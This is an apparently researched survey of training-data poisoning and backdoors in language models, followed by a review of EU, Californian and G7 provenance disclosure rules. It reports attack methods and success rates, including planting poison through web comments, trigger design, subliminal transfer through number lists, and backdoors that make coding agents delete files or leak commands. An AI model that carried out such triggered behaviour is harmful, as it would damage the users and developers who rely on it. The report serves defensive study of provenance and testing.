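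Poisoning a model during fine-tuning took even fewer examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 examples were enough to make the German switch work more than 80% of the time, across the same range of training set sizes. Fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, and one person could write 90 examples, so this poison could also enter at tier 1 or 2. Souly and colleagues note that there has been less research on how practical such an attack would be.

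The 250-document result is now a common shorthand for the threat. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) introduces the subject by claiming that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. That is true of the gibberish backdoor, but gibberish is a very simple behaviour to learn. The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards, and FineWeb alone contains almost 60 times as much text as that model's training data. Finally, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get it through crawling and filtering.

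### Getting a comment into the training data

Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted text would get through. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the public software that prepares Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
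|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would have to post closer to 6,300 comments, which automated software could easily do.

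The filters removed most pages, but for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with genuine comments 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Online adverts, another way to put text on someone else's page, failed completely because the crawler doesn't collect their contents.

The 0.13% and the 250 documents should not be combined too directly, because they involve different kinds of text. Graf and colleagues planted short questions and answers that read like normal comments. The documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, a large share of them random, so a quality filter would probably remove more of them. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims, such as the claim that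 one brand is better than another. The 0.13% estimate also covers only one set of filters, and some websites may block automated comments.

### Whether the poison survives later training

If post-training reliably removed backdoors, it would be the kill step that training data otherwise seems to lack.

Souly and colleagues found that more clean training weakened their backdoors. The German switch faded slowly as they continued training the partly trained model on clean text. In Llama, a long run of clean fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. They also tried a simple imitation of safety training, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar test on the 6.9-billion-parameter model brought it close to zero. But these examples trained nearly the opposite of the backdoor's behavior,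 and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not think to include them.

Clean data can also make a backdoor harder to notice if the model trains on it alongside the poison rather than afterwards. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which some digits from 0 to 4 carried a trigger and the false label 7. Without enough clean examples, the model labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even when the trigger was absent, which any tester would notice. With enough correctly labelled digits in the training data, it made the mistake only when the trigger was present.

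In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and tried to make them download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the web text. The models then went through three stages of clean post-training, as a commercial model might.

At a poison rate of 0.1%, or roughly half a million documents, the backdoor survived. With an everyday trigger, a folder name that includes a particular company's name, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the harmful command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. A rare string of symbols worked as a trigger for only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they scored as well as clean models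 on ordinary tests.

But 250 documents had no effect in any of the five runs that used that number. With 2,500, the attack worked for 1.4% of requests in the most successful run. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, it worked for 20.8% of requests in a model trained on 40 billion tokens, but for only 0.8% in a larger model trained on 100 billion. These were single runs, and repeated runs at the higher poison rate varied widely, so the difference could be chance. Still, it is some reason to doubt that a constant number of documents is enough for every kind of backdoor.

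Ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software update, worked best as poison. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were much less effective. This makes filtering harder, because such prose has no unusual format to search for.

Graf and colleagues tested a milder attack, closer to the kettle-brand claim. They trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, then measured how often each model preferred that company's name in paired sentences. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, after which the rate was 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for an unpoisoned model.

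The two studies also differ on the effect of model size. Larger models were easier to backdoor in the study by Hu and colleagues, but in the other study they lost more of the planted preference during fine-tuning. This may be because a preference between brands affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes, while a backdoor affects answers that clean fine-tuning data never includes. Neither study used a model larger than 4 billion parameters, so it is hard to know which trend would matter more in a commercial chatbot.

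### Live search and training

AI systems have already repeated nonsense that people put on the web in many cases. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to poisoning AI. Coordinated groups like this once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) reports that in February, Google's AI Overviews described Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath as a cat who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese.

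Both products summarise pages that a search engine has just found. The model reads the false claim when someone asks the question, and may never have trained on it. These cases show that AI systems can repeat false claims from the pages they read, but they are not evidence of poisoned training data.

An error from live search usually disappears when the page does, and the summary often links to its sources, so finding the page responsible may take one click. But a claim learned in training can remain after the page is gone, and the model can't reliably identify its source. A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask the same question with search turned off. If the model still repeats the claim, it probably learned it in training.

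Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, tries to affect AI training directly by giving website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026) notes in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it is unclear how many sites will join or whether AI companies can easily filter the code out.

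A project like this also faces a harder task than someone planting a backdoor, because it wants to make models worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by training models on different amounts of corrupted text. They found that it roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. The damage depends on ε, so the saboteurs would have to plant more pages as training sets grew, and a few hundred would make no noticeable difference.

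None of these studies found a backdoor that someone had actually planted in a commercial model through the web. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would be hard to find and developers rarely publish the records outsiders would need to look for one.

### What the domain, page and date add

Suppose the developer records the domain, page address and collection date of every document. EU disclosure rules require only a list of the main domains. How much the extra detail helps depends on how the poison got in.

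| How the poison got in | Domain only | Domain, page and date |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bought an expired domain | Looks like the old website | Can show that the copy dates from after the sale |
| Someone edited Wikipedia just before a copy | Shows only "Wikipedia" | Lets the developer check the article's edit history |
| Someone commented on another person's page | Points to the website's owner | Finds the page but not the commenter |
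| Someone broke into a reputable website | Makes the text look trustworthy | Narrows the search once the site knows when the break-in began |
| The site's own author planted it | Correct, but gives no warning | Correct, but gives no warning |

The date is most useful for expired domains. Suppose the hobby website's owner stops paying for its name and a stranger buys it in March. The archive has copies of the kettle page from January and June. Both copies have the same source in a list of domains, but the developer can use the dates and public registration records to keep the January copy and discard the June one. But somebody has to compare the two sets of records, and a change of ownership is usually innocent.

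A developer could check whether editors later reverted the version of a Wikipedia article it had collected, because Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit and its bulk copies identify which version of each article they contain.

Comments are harder to trace. If a stranger leaves the nonsense word in a comment under the kettle page, the page address leads to the engineer instead of the stranger. Software that extracts the text may also merge the article and comments, so that nobody can later tell who wrote which sentence. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what was added. That comparison requires dated records for each page.

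If an attacker breaks into a reputable website, any system that trusts sites by name will accept the poison. Carlini and colleagues call any choice of trusted domains "ad-hoc at best". They suggest that developers could instead accept only information that appears on many websites, so that an attacker would need to control more of them. But a claim posted in comments on thousands of sites could pass that test more easily than an accurate page on a niche subject such as limescale.

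Even a perfect record of a page rarely identifies its author. A commenter may be known only by a newly invented account name. Making comments harder to post may be more practical than tracing who posted them. Graf and colleagues found that 85% of the pages with comments used the publishing software WordPress, and their test copies of it accepted anonymous comments with the default settings. If WordPress's developers required people to log in by default, they could make mass commenting harder on many websites at once.

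## Data written by other models: when content shows no trace

Developers now train models on a good deal of text that other models wrote. The model behind a text is easier to identify than an anonymous commenter, but knowing which model wrote it doesn't settle whether it is safe to train on. In several experiments, models passed habits on to other models through lists of numbers that contained no sign of those habits, so someone reading the lists would have found nothing to remove.

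### Models as suppliers

The university group in the kettle example could have a language model turn each page into a question and an answer, write new answers to existing questions, or carry out tasks on a computer while the group records each step. Researchers call the model that produces such data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student.

The teacher model has its own supply chain. If the group at tier 2 used an outside company's model, that company is at tier 3, and whoever supplied the model's training data is at tier 4 or further back.

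Even a trustworthy teacher model can produce poisoned data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent: through a dataset, a downloaded model, or the teacher's environment. If an attacker tampered with a tool the teacher relied on, for example, the group collecting the data might record a trustworthy model doing what the attacker wanted.

A model can also influence training without writing any of the data. In one common method, the student writes several answers, a second model (the judge) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the judge's traits can pass to the student through the scores alone. When the researchers removed only the difference in scores between two judges, the transfer stopped. It did not happen with every trait or every student, but it happened often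 enough to justify listing the judge as a supplier, which a list of datasets would not do.

### A favourite animal passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of hidden transfer in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They gave a teacher model an instruction saying that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the one in the teacher's instruction.

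The strength of the effect depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in its replies after training on numbers written by a wolf-loving teacher model. Before training, it mentioned wolves in 8.9% of replies.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
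|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The two large figures both come from tests that used the same prompt as training, which worked much like a trigger although nobody had chosen it as one. A tester who changed the prompt would have seen little or no sign of the wolves.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights, which in practice means sharing a base model. Many open models share one, since about 90% of the models in the largest count descend from 161 root models. A developer that uses one version of its model to teach another may also meet the condition.

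Nief and colleagues describe two findings that help explain this. Zur and colleagues suggest that words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that making one more likely also makes certain unrelated ones more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal lies at the points where the teacher and student would have produced different numbers. When they left those points out of the training, the effect disappeared. If both are right, training a student to produce the teacher's numbers also makes it more likely to name the teacher's animal. A student with a different base model would have different entanglements, so the same numbers might not make it more likely to name that animal.

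Filtering fails because each number is ordinary on its own, and the preference appears only in the pattern of choices across thousands of lists.

### Fragile by accident, sturdier by design

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably spreads traits. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. The effect weakened if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

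Other results suggest the effect probably isn't just a quirk of LoRA. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Google's Gemma model picked up a hidden habit when the researchers trained all its weights, but it later lost the habit in most runs. Cloud and colleagues got reliable transfer in OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

Models can pass on more than animal preferences this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, a tendency to hack, and an improved ability to count letters also transferred, but that the effect is sensitive to the precise set-up. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned a modified version into an attack that worked regardless of which model wrote the data or which trained on it. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase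 every example. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

The disagreement is partly about whether the transfer is accidental or deliberate. Accidental transfer requires the right combination of base model, prompt and training settings, which may be uncommon. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so the fragility that Nief and colleagues found is less reassuring about deliberate poisoning.

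### Harmless alone, harmful together

In the digit experiment described earlier, clean data made a backdoor harder to notice. *Homeopathic Learning* also found backdoors that barely existed until someone added clean data.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for other users. The researchers then fine-tuned more copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them ordinary questions.

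| Training data | German replies when the user is Michael | German replies otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% | 0% |
| 30,000 clean lists | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% | 0% |

A longer training run doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had needed, the student still never answered in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4.0% of replies.

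The likely reason is that every poisoned example includes both a number task and the name Michael. Without other evidence, the model associates the German teacher's habits with the number task, which makes up most of the example. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so no German appears. The clean lists then give the model examples of the number task without the German teacher, leaving only the name to associate with German.

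The researchers express this in a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

*L* is the share of the teacher's trait that the student should show when the trigger is present. There are *p* poisoned examples and *n* clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the influence of the original model, which affects training as if the data included *a* extra examples of the task alone and *c* of the trigger alone, all without the trait. *c* is much larger than *a*.

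With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%, while adding any amount of unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. Because the constants are only illustrative, the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is little evidence for the formula. The formula also wrongly predicts that poison alone can never have much effect, since Gemma learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

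The effect also occurs with data that doesn't come from a teacher. In another test, the poisoned examples were 600 answers giving obsolete bird names copied from an 1838 book. Alone, they made Qwen3-8B reply like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time when the user was Michael. Adding 20,000 answers with current bird names raised this to 71.9%.

It also undermined a safety technique called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction openly asking for cheating to training examples of cheating, so that the model will not cheat when the instruction is absent. Under that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time at its peak, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When four-fifths of the training examples were harmless ones with a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instruction and stayed at 4.5%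 under the normal prompt.

Apart from the digit classifier, these experiments used two small open models, mostly with LoRA, and the researchers have not tested pretraining. A commercial model might behave differently. But even if the result holds only sometimes, it is a problem for anyone who approves data one supplier at a time.

### What one-at-a-time audits miss

Suppose one vendor sells the 5,000 poisoned lists and another sells the 100,000 clean ones. A careful developer trains a separate trial model on each vendor's data. Neither model answers in German, so both vendors pass. The developer then trains on both datasets, and the finished model answers Michael in German.

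The second vendor did nothing wrong, but it could look guilty. If the developer removed one vendor's data at a time to find the cause, the German would disappear in both cases. To tell which vendor had planted it, the developer would need to know how each had produced its lists.

Breadth therefore matters as much as depth. Even with a perfect record of the first vendor's data, back to the last tier, the developer would not know what else is in the mixture. Ten suppliers can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, far too many to test. It is more practical to test the full mixture the developer plans to use and retest it after adding a supplier. Even then, testers would not see the German output unless they mentioned Michael.

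Clean data had the strongest effect when it closely matched the poisoned data, which gives some reason to test combined data from two vendors that sell the same kind of examples before data from two that sell unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, German replies fell to zero. In the cheating experiment, though, one general dataset still raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 9.7%.

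Mixing suppliers can also make data safer. Schrodi and colleagues found earlier that, in ordinary subliminal learning, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the transfer. The trigger seems to explain why the German experiment turned out differently. When the researchers removed all the names, no student answered in German, whatever the mixture.

A trigger could be a name that an attacker chose, but it could also be one vendor's standard greeting or a subject that only one teacher wrote about. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from different sources, though nobody has yet tested whether this works. A page's lot code could also become a trigger, which is another reason to keep it out of the training text.

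### Poisoned models for coding agents

Developers who build on other people's models download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code on the user's computer.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and ran the poisoned checkpoints in three coding tools: Claude Code, Codex and Pi. When the agent came across the trigger during an ordinary task, a successful attack made it delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or give the attacker access to the computer. The team came from Northeastern University and Microsoft, and three of its members also worked on the blog post.

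The researchers placed the trigger in five public software projects that the models had not trained on. When half the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded in 84 to 95% of trials, depending on the model and the type of damage. When a quarter were poisoned, it succeeded in 33 to 63%. The researchers tested smaller shares with one type of damage, and the attack never worked in these projects at 10% or less. Without the trigger, the models almost never misbehaved.

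Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the backdoor in the smaller model. After further training, the model scored 35.6% on command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean original, and 40.9% on real software faults, compared with 42.9%. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time. The larger model stayed below its original on both tests, with 36.5% against 40.9% and 47.3% against 54.3%, partly because it ran out of time more often. A buyer who compared the two versions might notice that drop but would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

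The researchers also confined the backdoor to one coding tool. In that version, the larger model carried out the attack in 95% of trials in Claude Code and in none in Pi. A company that tested the model only in Pi before using it in Claude Code would have missed the backdoor.

Syros and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from, screening its behaviour, and testing it in the tool where it will run. They also recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and giving it only the access its task requires. The last two measures limit the damage from a backdoor that no record or test has revealed.

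Both models started as genuine releases from Alibaba, and the poison came in during later fine-tuning. A provenance record that named only the base model would therefore have been accurate but falsely reassuring. The record has to name everyone who trained the model after its release and give a hash of each version.

The amount of poison an attack needs also helps narrow down who could have supplied it. An anonymous commenter would struggle to supply a quarter of a fine-tuning dataset, but the model's publisher or a vendor that supplied much of the data could do it easily. These suppliers are likely to be at tier 1 or 2, much closer than the author of a web page. Other attacks can need less poison, since between 50 and 90 examples were enough for the simpler German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

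### What a record of the teacher can settle

When nobody can see anything wrong with a dataset, a record of who made it seems to be the best remaining evidence, but the model's name and version may not be enough. In the German experiment, the same version of the same model wrote both the poisoned and the clean lists, so those details could not have been used to tell them apart. A useful record would also have to include the instruction to answer in German, which was the difference between the two.

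| Field | Possible entry for the kettle data | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and exact version | The model, its release and its hash | Find everything that version wrote |
| Base model and later training | The original release and each later fine-tuning | See whether teacher and student share a base |
| Role | Rewrote pages as questions and answers | Include models that only scored answers |
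| Prompts | The full system prompt and the request for each page | Spot instructions unrelated to the task |
| Tools and setting | No web access | Judge whether someone could have misled the teacher |
| Filters | Removed answers that contradicted the page | Learn what the filter could have caught |

A developer worried about subliminal learning can use the entry for the base model to pick a teacher with a different base from the student's, which usually prevents accidental subliminal learning. This precaution is easy to take, but it does not rule out deliberate poisoning, because the attack by Draganov and colleagues worked across different models.

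Even with a complete record, the developer must still judge whether the teacher model is sound. The developer can test the teacher, which is as difficult as testing any other finished model, or ask for records of its training data, which the company that trained the teacher may refuse to release. If the company does release them, the developer has traced the data one tier further back and has the same problem there.

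Tracing the teacher model can still save work, because one model may have written dozens of datasets and a single investigation would cover them all. Without a record of which examples the teacher wrote, the developer would have to guess from their style, which would be hard with lists of numbers because they have very little style.

The supplier could also lie about the prompts. If the teacher is an open model, the developer can check by loading the same version, giving it the declared prompt, and calculating how likely it was to write each answer in the dataset. A hidden instruction should make the answers less likely on average, since it would have changed some of the teacher's choices. The difference might be too small to detect in a short dataset, but a larger dataset would improve the chance of detecting it. This check is possible only if the provenance record includes the teacher,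 its version and the declared prompt.

With a closed model, the developer usually can't calculate those likelihoods. The developer would need the company that runs the model to confirm the prompts from its logs, if it still has those logs.

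## What disclosure rules ask about training data

Since 2024, governments have begun to ask AI developers where their training data came from. The European Union and California require developers to publish a summary of that data, and security agencies in several countries have issued voluntary guidance. None of these rules or guidelines specifies how many tiers to trace, and most of what they require covers only tier 1.

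| Instrument | Tiers it reaches | Smallest unit named | Who sees the record | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 "SBOM for AI" (voluntary) | No number given | Dataset | Anyone the supplier gives it to | No outside body |
| EU training summary (binding) | Usually 1, sometimes 0 | Dataset or web domain | Everyone | EU officials check the form but not the data |
| California's AB 2013 (binding) | 1 | Dataset | Everyone | No audit, but the state can sue |
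| US and allied data security guidance (voluntary) | 1 | Dataset or model | The buyer | The buyer, where it can |

Zero tiers means that a developer may leave even its direct supplier unnamed.

### The G7 agencies' list for AI

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French agency ANSSI, presents them as what people can reasonably expect such an SBOM to contain.

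The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes ten fields for each dataset. The provenance field covers who created the dataset, which organisations contributed data, and how they collected, processed and labelled it. For synthetic data, it also covers how the data was generated. Another field holds a hash of the dataset file. If an image dataset consists of a list of web addresses, that hash can reveal changes to the list but not to the images at those addresses.

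The field for derivation is less clear. It is mainly a list of the software used to build the dataset, such as labelling and filtering tools. It should also reflect how a dataset "may be largely derived from another dataset". A supplier could take "largely" as permission to leave out small sources, such as the Omni-MATH questions, which made up only about 0.13% of Caco-1.3M.

The working group doesn't say how many levels of derivation to list. It says its fields add to the general ones for software, and CISA's 2026 software guidance calls for every level. One supplier might therefore trace its datasets back to their original sources, while another might name only one parent. Both approaches are allowed because all the elements are voluntary.

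The author digitally signs the list, but the document doesn't provide for anyone to check its contents. The working group acknowledges that a list "by itself is not sufficient" and that users need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. For datasets, there is very little to connect it to, because nobody keeps a database of bad datasets.

Voluntary guidance can still gain force through contracts. In a client note, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects companies and government buyers to request these lists more often.

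### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, and open-source models are not exempt. The detail required depends on where the data came from.

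| Source of the data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and the type, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own web crawling | The crawlers' names, the dates, the kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
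| Output of other AI models | The name of each model on the market, with a link to its summary, and information about any others |
| Data labelled by people the developer hired | A description in words |

A public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one type, such as text, that the developer trained on. Smaller companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

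In the kettle example, the developer bought a package of three datasets from a vendor. If the package isn't publicly known, the developer's summary can describe it as English text about household matters, without naming the vendor or any of the datasets, and so disclose no tiers of provenance.

If the developer had trained on FineWeb instead, it would have to name FineWeb but none of the websites in it. The Commission treats a ready-made collection as one dataset and gives snapshots of Common Crawl as examples. The list of domains covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl.

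The form requires slightly deeper disclosure for models. A developer that trained on output from another company's model must link to that model's summary if there is one, so a reader can trace the data to a second tier. The same applies to a model made by fine-tuning another. The form also covers models that give feedback during training, so it would include a judge that only scored answers. It does not require developers to disclose the prompts.

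### How the EU rule is working

Developers have had to publish summaries for new models since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the rule took effect. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

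For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for developers' training-content summaries in January 2026. They found only five documents, one of which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

The number has since grown. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin that includes Blankvoort and Pandit, listed 80 summaries by early December in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It also listed 46 models that it thought should have a summary but didn't. The lab gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which share a summary, got a C and a D+. The best grades mostly went to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

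These grades measure how well a summary fills in the form and helps people exercise their rights, so a good grade doesn't mean the record is deep. Bria AI's summary for Bria 3.2 got a B+ and an A+, even though the model uses only licensed data and the form requires very little information about such data.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports two gaps that matter more for poisoning. As of August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires the main ones. Most also said they used Common Crawl but didn't specify the version. An outsider who discovers a poisoned page needs the version to search the same crawl for it and to tell whether the developer's copy dates from before or after the attack.

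The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can require corrections to a training data summary, but the Commission has said it will not check whether a developer used specific content. A summary that left out a dataset could therefore pass if nothing in it looked wrong.

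### California's AB 2013

California's training data disclosure law has applied since 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must post a high-level summary on their websites before they release or substantially update a generative AI system for Californians. The law covers systems released since January 2022, and small companies get no general exemption. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data.

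The developer in the kettle example would have to name the source or owner of its package, presumably the vendor. None of the 12 topics covers the vendor's own suppliers.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms in their first filings under California's disclosure law and gave no details of particular datasets. OpenAI's filing groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

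xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law in December 2025. It argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak about how it builds its product. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which has weaker protection. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still comply.

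At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The answer could determine whether a state can require records that help against poisoning, because those records would have to be far more detailed than a high-level summary.

### What copyright rules leave out

Neither binding rule was written for security. The Commission says its form should help copyright holders, people whose personal data developers used, companies that build on the models, researchers, and competition. California defends its law as a way for people to compare AI systems and see where the systems' biases might come from. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes the intended readers of training data summaries as copyright holders, privacy advocates and critical researchers.

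A copyright holder can learn a lot from a list of the biggest sources, but poison can come from a very small source. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens of public text, the size of FineWeb. Under the EU's 3% threshold, it would not have to name any dataset smaller than 450 billion tokens. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters totaled about 420,000 tokens, less than a millionth of that cutoff.

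Post-training datasets are tiny compared with web text. The developer would probably not have to name Caco-1.3M or almost any other post-training dataset, although poisoning a model at that stage can take fewer than 100 examples.

The light treatment of licensed data also makes more sense for copyright than for catching poisoning. The Commission's reason is that rights holders already know about the agreements they signed. But the developer's customers don't, and a licensed dataset can contain a backdoor as easily as a free one.

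In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future criticizes the Commission for replacing precise figures for the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges. The three ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Readers can't work out from these which suppliers' data a developer mixed or in what proportions, and that mixture can determine whether a backdoor works. Neither the EU nor California requires a hash, so readers also can't tell which copy of a dataset the developer used.

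The EU form would be more useful in a case like LAION-5B, the image dataset in which researchers found child abuse material. A dataset that large would usually exceed the 3% threshold, so people could search the summaries to find which models used it directly. They could not do this for a small poisoned dataset.

### The security agencies' 2025 guidance

The data security guidance that NSA and its partner agencies published in 2025 addresses poisoning directly, but it is less useful as a disclosure rule because it is voluntary and relies mainly on the buyer. It suggests a certificate of no known compromised data, but this comes from the direct supplier, so it stops at tier 1 even when the package contains pages from tier 6. The buyer cannot easily check that promise, but having it in writing may support a claim against the vendor if the data turns out to be poisoned.

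### Formats that computers can read

The G7 agencies did not specify a machine-readable format for records. Two widely used formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how an open working group added dataset fields to SPDX. The version it released in April 2024 has 18 of these fields, covering a dataset's origins, suppliers, collection, size, processing, intended uses and known biases. Only six are compulsory, so a valid SPDX record can contain very little information about a dataset. The group required so few because it wanted people to adopt the format and preferred fields that most projects could already fill in.

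CycloneDX lists a dataset as a component, with hashes and links to outside information, according to *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival format, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials. *TAIBOM* argues that SPDX and CycloneDX can both store a hash but have no systematic way to record a dataset's version history or link a version to the models trained on it. If someone found poison in the third version of a dataset, the records might not show which models were trained on that version.

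With TAIBOM, the supplier signs a declaration of each dataset's version, hash, source address, licence and time of access. Further signed records link a group of datasets to the training settings and the finished weights. If anyone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the declared one. An investigator can follow the links from a poisoned version to every model whose developer declared using it.

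Safronov and colleagues may overstate what the other formats lack. They write that SPDX treats datasets as generic files, but the version that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe has separate fields for datasets.

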